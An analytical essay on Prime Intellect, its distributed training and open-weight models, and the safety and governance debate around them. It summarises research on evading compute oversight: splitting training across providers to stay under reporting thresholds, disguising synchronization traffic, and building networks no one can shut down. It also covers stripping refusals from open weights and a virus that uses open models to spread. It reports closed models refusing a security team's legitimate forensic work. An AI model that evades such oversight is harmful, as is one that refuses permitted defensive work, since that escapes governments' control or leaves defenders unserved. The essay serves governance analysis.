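# Prime Intellect's stance on AI safety, open weights and concentration of power

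## Prime Intellect and its mission

Prime Intellect is a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for AI, sells tools for training AI models and publishes models that anyone can download. Johannes Hagemann and Vincent Weisser, its chief executive, founded it in 2023 and introduced it publicly in April 2024. They hold that the main danger of advanced AI is that a few companies and states will control it, and that open models are the remedy. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much open models would help and what new dangers they would bring.

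The company shares its name with the superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at most intellectual work) in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel that Roger Williams published online in 2002. In the book, a computer with built-in orders to protect people learns to rewrite physical reality, takes control of it, and ends death and want, but some of the people in its care come to hate the result.

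In its launch post, Prime Intellect (2024) presented Hagemann as a researcher who had worked on training large models at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Weisser had led AI work at Molecule, a company in the overlap between science and cryptocurrency, and helped start VitaDAO, a collective that funds longevity research and whose members govern it through blockchain votes. Much of the company's first plan seems to combine their two backgrounds.

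### Open weights, closed models and distributed training

A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through a service, which the owner can monitor, restrict or shut off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. The training data and code may still be secret, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Prime Intellect also publishes much of its training code.

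Prime Intellect started from the idea of distributed training. Labs usually train a large model inside one data center, on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The chips have to exchange results after every small adjustment to the weights, which would take far longer than the computing over ordinary internet links. To exchange results less often, Prime Intellect builds on DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. It then sends out only the difference between its starting and ending weights, as Hagemann explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, a podcast interview recorded soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The sites merge these differences into one updated model and start again. defi-kai's undated commentary *Prime Intellect's Case for Decentralized AI* puts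 the interval at 500 steps and the reduction in network traffic at roughly 2,000-fold.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to how the attempts score, suits scattered machines even better. Much of the work is producing attempts, which machines can do without communicating with each other. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, the April 2025 post that opened one such training run to the public, describes how the work is divided. Contributors' machines generate attempts and score them. Other machines check that the contributors ran the right model, since a stranger could otherwise submit output from one that needs less computing power. A smaller group of machines then updates the weights and sends them back out. In the company's own experiments, contributors' copies of the model could lag four updates behind without hurting the result. A machine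 with four consumer graphics cards was enough to take part.

### The masterplan of April 2024

Prime Intellect's launch post set out a four-step "masterplan". The first step was to gather GPUs from many cloud providers into one marketplace where customers could compare prices and rent what they needed. The company owned few if any of the machines. "We're more like Airbnb" than a hotel, Weisser said on the podcast. A beta version was already running at launch, and the company pitched it to people the big labs had left behind. Interviewed for *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024), Weisser described university researchers without enough computing capacity on one side, Silicon Valley giants working behind closed doors on the other, and "no middle ground" between them.

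Step two was to write the software for distributed training. The first release, OpenDiLoCo, came out in July 2024, judging by the dates on Prime Intellect's blog. Step three was to use that software to train open models with outside contributors, in language, coding, agents and science. This step produced the INTELLECT series of language models and METAGENE-1, a model of genetic sequences meant to help detect pandemics. Nobody was earning a stake at that stage. Weisser said on the podcast that contributors had so far given their computing power in kind and were "more like friends and sponsors".

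Step four, which dealt with ownership, was to launch a "decentralized protocol" and "collaboratively build towards aligned AGI that benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and it is aligned if it pursues the aims that people intend. A decentralized protocol is a set of shared rules and software that no single party runs, as with the Ethereum blockchain. People who supplied computing power, code or money would receive a share in the models they helped to make. Contributors would govern the models collectively, and the models would earn money through "programmable licenses".

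The post has very little on how any of this would produce an aligned AGI. The closest it comes is a line about exploring forms of decentralized governance "to align AI progress with collective human values". That addresses who decides what an AI is for. Misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that neither its makers nor its users intended, is a separate problem that could affect a model with many owners as easily as a model with one.

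### From collective ownership to owning the loop

By 2025 the company had a new phrase for its goal, the "open superintelligence stack", where "stack" means all the layers of hardware and software needed to train and run a model. The exact date of the change is hard to establish. Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025) is dated February 28, 2025, but someone has probably reworded the page since, because it lists "hosted evaluations" among the things to come next, and the company released a product of that name only in May 2026. ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025), published the following day, describes the company as building "a peer-to-peer protocol" for collectively creating and sharing "sovereign open-source AI". The company's current page doesn't use the word "protocol". ChainCatcher covers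 cryptocurrency and had reason to emphasize that aspect, but its wording is much closer to the masterplan. The new vocabulary does seem to date from 2025, since the April 2025 post on INTELLECT-2 closes with a call for "truly open superintelligence".

By July 2026, Prime Intellect's pitch had changed again. *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* begins by repeating the complaint that training frontier models (the most capable of their time) from scratch had concentrated them "in a handful of labs". The company's proposed solution is now reinforcement learning, which lets companies "own their model optimization loop". A business takes an existing open model, trains it on its own tasks, deploys it, collects the failures and trains it again. Prime Intellect's main example is Ramp, a financial software firm, which trained a model to find answers in spreadsheets. The two companies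 report that the model was 4% more accurate than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at that one task, and 27% faster.

In this version, the customer is the owner. Under the masterplan, contributors were to hold shares in common models, whereas the 2026 announcement offers each firm a "compounding moat", an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. The offer does not require customers to publish the weights of the models they train. This could still spread control of AI more widely than if everyone rented from three or four labs, but that control would go to companies. On the podcast, Weisser had said the biggest risk was superintelligence in the hands of states and for-profit corporations "instead of, like, everyone".

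Some of the original ambition remains. The same announcement describes a small team racing the best-funded closed labs to build superintelligence "in the open", and lists automating AI research among the company's next bets. It does not use the words "aligned" or "safety". That omission is weak evidence about what the founders believe, because a funding announcement is a sales document. But the 2024 post was one too, and it included the phrase "aligned AGI".

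The company's products have changed along with its pitch. *Prime Intellect*, by the investment-research firm Sacra, lists GPU rental, managed training, inference (running a finished model for users) and sandboxes (sealed-off computers where AI agents can practice). The managed training service, called Lab, became generally available in May 2026. In August the company released an open-source program for running AI agents. In October it bought Moondream, a Seattle startup, largely for technology that makes models run faster, and Bishop (2026), in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*, called the buyer an "AI cloud company". By late November the headline on the homepage, Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*, addressed businesses that want custom models. The page still mentions "distributed training", as a use for the fast links between machines inside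 a rented cluster.

### What became of the protocol

Prime Intellect kept working on the protocol for about a year after the masterplan. CoinFund, one of its first investors, had backed the company on the idea that developers would, in CoinFund's words, "tokenize their models for collective ownership", meaning divide them into tradable digital shares. In its investor update for October 2024, Prime Intellect (2024) said it was looking for a "Founding Protocol Engineer" and planning a protocol event during Ethereum's developer conference that November.

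Weisser gave the fullest account of the intended structure on the podcast in early 2025. Prime Intellect was an ordinary Delaware corporation, but a nonprofit foundation would govern the network, and the company would become one contributor among many. Weisser's model was Ethereum, which its co-founder Vitalik Buterin could no longer shut down. When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether contributors would get a token that they could resell and that gave them a say in governance, Weisser said the network was heading in that direction, declined to give a timeline and promised more details soon. Under such a design, the founders would also eventually lose the power to switch the network off, which would help guard against a takeover by one company but could make a dangerous model harder to stop.

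The idea was still part of the public pitch in May 2025, when The Index (2025), another podcast, introduced Weisser by describing "crypto-economic incentives" that would reward contributors and decentralize ownership. According to defi-kai, Prime Intellect also put part of the idea into practice by running a test version of the protocol on Base, an existing blockchain network, and planned a token and later a dedicated network. That commentary probably describes mid-2025, because it calls INTELLECT-2 the largest model of its kind to date and does not mention the model that followed in November 2025.

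There appears to be no public record that the full protocol later launched or that the foundation was created, and no statement that the company has given up on either. A December 2025 copy of Prime Intellect's public code listing shows that the protocol was last updated on July 23, 2025. None of the posts on the company's blog through June 2026 has a title announcing a launch, a token or a foundation, and neither the July 2026 funding announcement nor the November 2026 homepage mentions any of the three. Sacra still lists tokenized ownership among the ways the company could grow, but reports no income from it. Work may be continuing in private, but on the public evidence, the company carried out three of the masterplan's four steps, and the remaining step, which was supposed to spread ownership among many people, stopped at a test version.

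### Investors, revenue and commercial interest

The company has announced three rounds of funding, for a total of just over $150 million.

| Announced | Amount | Led by | Others taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $5.5 million | Distributed Global and CoinFund | Compound, Collab+Currency, Juan Benet with Protocol Labs |
| February 2025 | $15 million | Founders Fund | Menlo Ventures, Andrej Karpathy, Clem Delangue |
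| July 2026 | $130 million | Radical Ventures | Nvidia, Intel and Dell, through their investment arms |

Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) put the valuation in the July 2026 round at $1 billion. The company said at the time that it had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue, a figure that projects recent sales over a full year. In October 2024 its customers had spent $332,000 on the platform in a month, or about $4 million a year at that pace. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the growth is large either way. It is weaker evidence of profit, because a marketplace has to pay the owners of the machines it rents out.

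Prime Intellect's backers changed along with its pitch. Cryptocurrency investors led the first round, when the company was pitching collective ownership. By the third, new investors included chip and server makers, which gain when more firms train their own models. Nvidia now supplies the GPUs, owns a stake, and has worked with Prime Intellect on training tasks for its own Nemotron models. On the podcast, Weisser had called Nvidia's position in AI chips a monopoly and said he hoped to help erode it. Sacra lists dependence on Nvidia's supply chain among the company's risks. That dependence is also awkward for the mission, because open weights alone don't reduce one supplier's control over the hardware.

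Prime Intellect makes its money by renting out GPUs and selling training software and hosting for open models. More businesses and governments will need these services if they come to believe, as the company argues, that AI should not belong to a few closed labs. Legal limits on publishing weights would hurt the company, and so might compute governance, the oversight of AI by tracking or limiting the large stocks of chips needed to train it. Sacra also warns that if closed models keep getting cheaper and better, fewer customers will train their own. The founders therefore now have a financial interest in the argument, since their billion-dollar company does better the more people agree with them. That doesn't make them wrong about concentration of power, and Weisser was already making the argument when the company had a $5.5 million seed round and a beta website.

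## The founders' case for open models

Weisser and Hagemann made their fullest case for open models in conversation with the host of The Cognitive Revolution in early 2025, and never set it out formally. They argued that superintelligence will probably arrive soon, and that if a few states and companies control it, everyone else will lose most of their say over the future, even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. They concluded that it would be safer for many people to have comparable AI, which open models would give them.

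### Why concentration worries them most

Weisser thought superintelligence would probably come within a decade. He believed forecasts by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had held up surprisingly well, and he gave high odds to the timelines described by the heads of the big labs. He expected quick progress in coding and math, because computers can simulate and check the work, but slower progress in curing diseases. Products would also have to be extremely reliable before people used them for anything important, since nobody wants an investment agent that loses all their money 1% of the time. Little has happened since to contradict this part of his argument.

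Weisser then imagined a world in which AIs do most of the work almost for free. "Execution is cheap. Ideas are worth everything," he said. Income would depend less on having a job and more on owning capable AI. People with a share in it might live a bit like today's billionaires, who could stop working but mostly don't, while everyone else would depend on whatever governments and companies chose to pay them. Weisser expected something like a universal basic income by default, perhaps funded by AI's profits and eroded by inflation, but he wanted people to own part of the AI instead.

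This is why Hagemann ranked concentrated control as the biggest risk. He said the most dangerous outcome would be a world with only one superintelligence.

The founders' argument depends on the idea that a perfectly aligned AI could be dangerous, though neither said so on the podcast. An AI successfully aligned to a handful of executives or officials would give them a workforce that never refuses an order, leaks a document or quits. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them, which has limited what they can do. A dependable superintelligence could remove that limit. This is probably the best part of the founders' case, because the danger doesn't require a technical failure and better alignment makes it worse.

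The founders' ranking of concentrated power above loss of control is harder to defend. Someone can agree that concentrated control would be terrible and still think that losing control of AI would be worse, since people might recover from a dictatorship but not from extinction. The founders therefore need a reason to think loss of control is unlikely. When Labenz, the host, asked Weisser whether he shared the worry that things could get out of hand, Weisser compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the internet, which caused a lot of upheaval but did far more good than harm. But the worry is that AI, unlike steam engines or web servers, might pursue aims of its own.

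### Many superintelligences, and d/acc

The founders argue that if one superintelligence is dangerous, many might keep each other in check. Labenz put this more clearly than they did when he introduced their vision, describing a wide range of AIs that make everyone more capable at the same time, so that no one can dominate the rest. Weisser argued that people can't protect themselves against an AGI unless they have one too, and mentioned cyberattacks and biological threats.

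Weisser connected this to d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive and decentralizing technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization and democracy, and "acc" for acceleration. Its supporters look for specific dangers and try to get protections built first, rather than holding all technology back or pushing all of it forward equally. Weisser gave the example of pandemics, arguing that early detection and ready vaccines could keep the next outbreak from becoming a disaster, whatever its cause. Prime Intellect's contribution to detection was METAGENE-1. He also blamed COVID on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) involving the United States and China, with much more certainty than the evidence supports.

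This reasoning works well for METAGENE-1 and for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which Weisser cited as having a huge upside and very little risk of misuse. It works less well for a general-purpose model. Attackers and defenders can both use a model that is good at finding security holes in software, so releasing its weights speeds up both attack and defense. Which side gains more depends on the field. A company can sometimes patch a security hole in a day, but making and distributing a new vaccine takes months. The same release could therefore help defenders against hackers and leave them worse off against a pathogen.

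There is now at least one real case of the kind Weisser had in mind. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, suffered a break-in to its production systems in the summer of 2026. The leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the break-in. But attackers can also use a model that doesn't refuse, and closed labs could fix this particular problem by loosening the restrictions for security teams they have vetted.

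The wider claim, that many superintelligences are safer than one, depends on conditions the founders didn't discuss. The AIs would have to be roughly equal in power, and open weights don't ensure that, because a company with a million GPUs can run far more copies of a model than someone with a gaming computer. They would also have to be different enough not to fail together. If thousands of owners start from the same few open models, a hidden flaw in one model could affect many AIs at once.

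Above all, each AI would have to serve its owner. If the AIs pursued their own aims, they might still balance each other, but people would have no part in that balance. The founders' remedy for concentrated power therefore depends on someone having mostly solved misalignment.

### Openness as a safety measure

Weisser also argued that openness makes models safer, and said the world would be much safer if every frontier model were fully open source. He reasoned that if society is going to hand over health care and children's education to AI, people should be able to examine and test it. Outsiders can do more with an open model than send it requests. Some can search for ways around its safeguards while others work on fixes, which should make the model more robust faster.

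He therefore took the unusual position that closed models should face stricter rules than open ones, because openness already provides scrutiny that closed models lack. He said the owners of closed models should have to show their code to outside experts and let those experts run deeper tests than an ordinary user can.

His main evidence was an analogy to the basic building blocks of the internet and the code of blockchains such as Ethereum, which are also open. People attack them constantly, and in his view this has made them extremely safe. The comparison is good for the code that runs a model, but weaker for the weights. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that researchers understand only in small part. Access to them allows better tests but doesn't reveal what the model will do in every situation.

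The bigger difference is that people running a web server want its security holes repaired, while someone who wants a model's help making a weapon will keep the old copy instead of taking the fix. In 2016 an attacker exploited public code to drain The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and the community undid the theft by agreeing to change the shared ledger. An agreement like that can't change copies of a model on private machines.

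That also weakens the case for lighter rules on open models. The owner of a closed model can correct a mistake after release and the publisher of an open one can't, so testing before release matters more for open models. Someone could still support Weisser's demand for deeper outside testing of closed models while wanting equally strict testing of open ones.

Lucas Atkins, technology chief of Prime Intellect's partner Arcee AI, which trains open models with Prime Intellect's help, has since made a more modest claim. In AI Engineer's *Local Models* (2026), a conference panel that included Weisser, he complained that people confuse trust with safety. For him, trusting a model means knowing what is running and being sure of keeping it. His example was Anthropic's suspension of its Fable model, which he said drove companies to Chinese open models that nobody could take away. AI Engineer's write-up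 of the panel confirms the suspension, which Anthropic later lifted, but notes that the account of customers moving is Atkins's own. A company that depends on a closed model does risk losing access to it, which is a good reason to want open weights whether or not open models behave better.

### Doom estimates and the safety movement

On The Cognitive Revolution, Weisser called "p(doom)", the probability that AI will end in catastrophe, "not extremely useful as a concept" and then dangerous. He said he had met too many people who gave a figure such as 20% but could not explain it and had taken it from someone else. He especially criticized basing policy on confident predictions about events that nobody can foresee.

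It is reasonable to distrust numbers like these, but Weisser also made two judgments about probability and gave little support for either. He said that the odds favor good outcomes over shorter time frames, and that a single world government would probably be a bigger risk than the "sci fi scenarios" it was supposed to prevent. A body strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere would certainly hold the kind of power he fears. But most proposals for regulating AI fall far short of a world government, so this is an argument against only the most extreme of them.

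Weisser also made a more personal charge, that many of the people who had fought for alignment, safety and good policy now served the goals of the big labs that had co-opted them. He claimed to know "extremely worrying" stories about how almost all of the labs seek power, including stories about people the safety community admires. He also said that some of the biggest funders of AI policy work regretted their donations and would say so publicly. He gave no names or details on the podcast, so listeners could not check these claims. His suspicion is not absurd, because a large lab can afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller competitor out of business. But this only shows that a lab has a motive, and he needed evidence about what particular people had done.

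He still supported technical safety work. He thought the labs' steps on safety and alignment were reasonable, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He wanted more funding for superalignment, the effort to align AI that is smarter than people. He favored keeping humans involved in autonomous research and developing such systems in small steps, with testing before wide release. He also accepted that a small minority would misuse AI, and said that stopping them should be the focus. He pointed out that most people use cars and the internet lawfully, but this may be less reassuring for a very capable AI, because one person could do far more damage with it than with a car.

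### Regulating chips and models

Weisser was harshest about compute governance, which he called "extremely naive" and "extremely dangerous". Following the physicist David Deutsch, he compared it to regulating code or math. GPUs sit in thousands of data centers around the world and in many people's homes. If one country restricts them, he argued, the work moves to places that are harder to watch. He gave the example of Bitcoin mining, which uses large numbers of computers to run the currency's network. After China banned it, much of it moved to the United States and other places with cheap energy. Hagemann added that even the biggest labs would have to spread their training over several sites, because they could not get enough power in one place.

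Bitcoin mining shows that a national ban can push an industry abroad, but not that the industry then escapes oversight, since regulators can still reach it in the United States. Some of Weisser's other remarks on the podcast also count against his argument. He said that the clusters with 100,000 GPUs or more could be counted on one hand, and he described Nvidia as having a near-monopoly. If only a few sites are that large and most of the chips come from one company, governments should be able to track the biggest training runs fairly easily. His argument would be much stronger if people could train frontier models on scattered machines, which depends on how far distributed training can scale.

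He also had a broader objection to regulation, which was that well-meaning people obey the rules and bad actors ignore them. That may be true of criminals, but the actors he fears most are states and giant companies, and the companies at least are easy to find and have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Rules aimed only at the largest labs could restrain the power that worries him. He came close to saying this when he asked for stricter rules on closed models.

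Both of the laws he criticized were poor tests of his view. He called the EU AI Act one of the worst ideas Europe had had, said it had improved nothing and had hurt small AI companies, and cited Europe's regulators as one reason he and Hagemann had left. Most of the Act's obligations had not yet taken effect when he said this, so it was too early to judge their effects. Companies might still have left in anticipation of them, but the only evidence he offered was his own experience.

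Weisser's other example was California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and publish safety plans. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, so it could not have caused the harm Weisser attributed to the European law. Weisser reported that even the bill's supporters now thought they should have pursued it at the national level. That is an objection to a state acting alone, and it doesn't address whether safety plans are a good idea.

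### What the internet analogy leaves out

Weisser used the internet to make two points that are hard to reconcile. When he argued that openness is safe, he described the internet as a success built from open parts that anyone could inspect. At the end of the podcast, he said people had lost the internet to "platform monopolies" and he didn't want them to lose superintelligence in the same way.

A few companies came to dominate the internet even though its basic protocols stayed open. They did it by owning things others could not easily copy, such as huge collections of data and networks of users. Similarly, everyone might be able to download an open-weight model while a few companies control the chips, the customers and the means to improve it.

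Weisser's answer at the time was the user-owned network modeled on Ethereum, which would give thousands of people a reason to work on it. This addressed the problem more directly than open weights do. But Ethereum's users share control of a ledger and the programs that run on it, which is weak evidence that thousands of owners could govern a superintelligence. There is no public sign that Prime Intellect has launched its own version, so that part of the answer is untested.

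### The argument in 2026

The founders' aim sounded much the same in May 2025, when The Index's *Building & Training Open AI Intelligence* described Weisser as wanting superintelligence to be "a public good, not a private monopoly". By 2026 he was putting more weight on the means of improving models. AI Engineer's 2026 profile, *Vincent Weisser*, reports his view that access to weights means little if a handful of companies still control the infrastructure for improving them. In June 2026 Prime Intellect gave a similar reason for joining Nvidia's coalition for open models, saying that the coalition's members could now offer outside teams all the tools to keep training a model after its release.

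He had also become more cautious in his claims about open models. In early 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, he said that open models had closed the gap and that most closed labs, including Anthropic, were "officially behind". On the 2026 panel, according to AI Engineer, he predicted that open models would stay close to the frontier and might narrow the gap if closed labs slowed down. This more cautious position is sensible. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A gap that small supports the argument that open models can limit the labs' power, but people defending themselves with open models could still face an attacker with a stronger closed model for several months at a time.

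The threat of restrictions on open models became more concrete that same month. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the best American ones, prompted dozens of companies to sign a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Prime Intellect is listed as a signatory on the August copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories make many of the same arguments Weisser had made on the podcast: that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

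The signatories also concede that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Weisser had not conceded this on the podcast, even after Labenz raised it. Their answer is that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That would make sense for a product its maker could recall, but copies of open weights will already be in circulation by the time someone demonstrates the harm.

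The list of signatories is a little awkward for the founders' case because it includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, some of the giants whose control of AI Weisser had warned about. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. A company's support for open weights evidently doesn't show that it wants to spread power.

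Weisser's newer emphasis on infrastructure partly explains why. A cloud company can welcome open weights because its customers still have to rent machines to run them. When the moderator of the 2026 panel asked Weisser why people need open access to the industry's "knobs and dials", he answered with the company's pitch to businesses that want custom models, according to AI Engineer's transcript. That answer does little for people without a company, a supply of GPUs or a specialized task, even though they were also supposed to have a superintelligence.

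## Responses from the AI safety community

Few people who work on AI safety seem to have responded to Prime Intellect by name. Nathan Labenz raised the most direct objections when the founders came on his podcast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written about the company's training runs in his newsletter, and some papers on AI governance use the company as an example. On AI safety forums, the company has drawn little beyond brief reactions to INTELLECT-1, the model it trained across several continents in late 2024.

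Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the entire economy, had a much rougher reception when it launched in April 2025. Clark collected some of the replies in *Import AI 409*. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, called it another entrant in the race to AGI. Holly Elmore, a leader of the Pause AI movement, wrote "You are a traitor." Clark thought the replies looked like "ideological purity tests", and traced the anger to the fact that many of the people involved came from Epoch, an independent group that measures AI progress. Prime Intellect's founders came from a German AI company and the crypto world, so nobody had the same reason to feel betrayed, which may explain the quiet response to Prime Intellect better than approval would.

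### Nathan Labenz's objections

Labenz shared the founders' fear of concentrated power, which he compared to drugs that are harmless as leaves but dangerous when purified. He liked their vision of many AIs keeping each other in check but doubted that the balance would last. Early in their conversation, he told Weisser that he struggled to picture a "stable equilibrium" and asked for a more concrete vision.

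Weisser responded by predicting that people would direct large numbers of AIs at work, still pay for human waiters and childminders, and spend more time on art and family. That may be right, but it doesn't explain what would stop one owner of AI from pulling ahead of the others. Labenz, in the introduction he recorded afterwards for The Cognitive Revolution, was still unsure that society could stay stable "with AI changing everything everywhere all at once". He added that nobody else had offered a credible big-picture plan either.

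Labenz objected most sharply after Weisser claimed that openness makes models safer. He replied that having a model's weights makes it only somewhat less of a black box. Labenz had a small investment in Goodfire, a startup that studies what happens inside models, including Meta's Llama 3. Even so, he said, nobody was close to showing that a Llama model was fully under control.

He then pointed out that a developer can't take a release back, and used DeepSeek's work on R1 to show why this matters. DeepSeek had trained existing mid-sized open models to reason far better. Labenz suspected that the original developers, if asked beforehand, would have greatly underestimated how well those models could ever do on math benchmarks. A developer could therefore test a model, find it harmless and publish it, and someone could later discover a training method that makes every existing copy dangerous.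 He thought the world had so far been safe mainly because the available models were weak.

Better testing doesn't fully answer this objection, since a test can only measure what a model does with the methods known at the time. A developer could try to strengthen the model itself before release, or leave a wide safety margin, but would still be guessing how much future methods will change what the model can do.

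Neither founder answered, partly because Labenz ended the point by praising METAGENE-1 and asking about that instead. He liked the model because its design limits what anyone can do with it. It handles only 512 tokens (short chunks of genetic sequence) at a time, which is enough to spot something odd in wastewater but far too little to write out a whole genome. He asked which other projects had this property, and doubted that a general-purpose AI scientist would. Weisser suggested a model of a virtual cell and an automated scientist that people could supervise, though anyone could run the latter unsupervised if its weights were public.

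Labenz later proposed a compromise. Many large models consist of "experts", groups of weights of which only a few are active at a time. If a developer could confine knowledge of virology to one expert, it could publish the model without that expert. Hagemann thought this was possible but would probably produce a worse model, because experts don't specialize by subject on their own. The founders didn't say whether they thought the compromise was worth the loss in performance.

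### Jack Clark on the training runs

In December 2024, Clark called INTELLECT-1 "a big deal" in his newsletter, Import AI (2024), although the model was small and unremarkable by frontier standards. He was interested in how distributed training would affect policy. A government that wants to know who could train a frontier model can fairly easily track cloud customers with 5,000 GPUs, but customers with 100 GPUs are much harder to track, and distributed training would let them train models together. Companies under export controls could also pool the few advanced chips they had. Clark concluded that anyone working in AI policy should closely follow startups like Prime Intellect.

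He returned to the subject in April 2025, when INTELLECT-2 began training. It had 18 contributors at the time he wrote. He noted that much of AI policy assumes that only a very few organizations can gather enough computing power to train powerful systems. In his view, "loose federations" of smaller organizations could join them if models like INTELLECT-2 turned out to be good and economically useful.

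By March 2026 Clark sounded more reserved. In *ImportAI 449* he discussed Covenant-72B, a larger model that another group had trained over the internet. He estimated that the run used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a modern frontier model, and called the result "a long way from the frontier". He could imagine distributed training producing many of the models that run on people's own devices, while closed models trained on huge clusters continued to dominate the cloud. The most capable AI would then stay about as concentrated as it is now, which is the outcome Prime Intellect's founders set out to prevent.

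Weisser cited Clark in support when he criticized compute governance on The Cognitive Revolution in early 2025. He said Clark had commented on Prime Intellect's work and concluded that "those folks need to update". He then said that compute governance makes no sense given decentralized training, but it is unclear from the transcript whether he was still reporting Clark's view or giving his own.

The first part is a fair summary of the December 2024 newsletter. The second would go well beyond it, since Clark had written that distributed training makes many things in AI policy harder, and telling policy people to watch a company closely makes little sense if oversight is hopeless. Clark may have said something stronger elsewhere. Prime Intellect had quoted him more carefully in its call for contributors to INTELLECT-1, which cited his observation that nobody had yet efficiently trained a model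 of that size on machines spread around the world and presented the run as an attempt to do it.

### What compute governance relies on

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that governments can use them to identify who is training one. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on consumer machines, repeats four reasons why chips can be regulated, taken from earlier work by Sastry and colleagues. Regulators can detect large stocks of chips, keep chips from particular buyers and count them, and the supply chain depends on so few companies that a rule can cover most of it.

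Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) counts as a potential "systemic risk", and its developer has to report details to the EU. Import AI estimated in 2024 that this much computing cost about $7 million. Regulators use computing power as a proxy for capability, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, compute thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition, because someone might train a dangerous model across many clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.

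*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), which uses Prime Intellect as one of its main examples, describes how a developer could split one training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a job big enough to report. The providers might notice the machines exchanging data, but only if they shared information with each other, and there would be little traffic to notice. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the sites synchronized once every 38 minutes. The developer could also delay some of those exchanges to disguise the pattern.

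Shutting a model down could also become harder. Kryś and colleagues don't think open weights alone make a shutdown impossible, because running a model at scale still takes expensive hardware, most of it in data centers that a government can reach. But if the participants' machines in a network coordinated directly with each other, there would be no operator that a government could order to stop. No training network fully worked this way when they wrote, but they cited Prime Intellect for the goal of building one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same problem and calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile".

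Prime Intellect is now less of a worry in this respect because its protocol seems to have stalled. A regulator could require it to check who its customers are, as with any other cloud company.

Kryś and colleagues also argue that computing power will matter as much as before. Distributed training changes where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs, so they expect export controls to stay relevant and the companies with the most chips to stay ahead. Those companies can adopt any improvement in distributed training, and Hagemann pointed out that they need the method themselves because of limits on electricity. Distributed training, which the founders present as a counterweight to the big labs, may therefore end up helping the labs more.

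*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Mueller the more sweeping objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over all of the world's computers. Weisser's comparison with regulating math is similar. But regulators only need to watch enough computers that the rest couldn't together carry out a dangerous training run.

The number of GPUs needed to train a dangerous model will keep changing, which seems a more serious problem than the one Mueller raises. Better methods tend to reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so distributed runs could stay far behind the frontier and still become dangerous. Published weights make this easier, because a group can start from someone else's model and skip the most conspicuous part of the training. The reinforcement learning that follows suits scattered machines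 well, and a threshold based only on the original training run wouldn't count it. Labenz's worry about R1 is therefore closely connected to Clark's about people with 100 GPUs.

*The Closing Window* suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring begins. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or give that job to intelligence agencies. Each measure would reach further into ordinary computing, and the paper acknowledges that lower limits would make tracking more difficult and intrusive. Weisser's fear of an overbearing state is a stronger objection to these measures than to rules for a few enormous data centers.

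### The general case against open frontier weights

The arguments in this part are about open frontier models in general, not Prime Intellect specifically, but most of them also apply to a company that wants superintelligence built in the open.

One concern about open weights is that users can remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse requests such as help with a weapon, but that training is stored in the same weights as the rest of what the model learned. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. A business that adapts an open model to its own spreadsheets also relies on being able to retrain it, so it is hard to allow that use while preventing the removal of safeguards.

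Nobody can monitor misuse on a private machine either. In *Import AI 467*, Clark described a prototype computer virus researchers built that runs open-weight models on the machines it infects to work out how to infect more. No company could stop such a virus by closing an account. The seriousness of this concern depends on what an attacker could already do without the newest open model, so Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to assess the "marginal risk" of decentralized AI.

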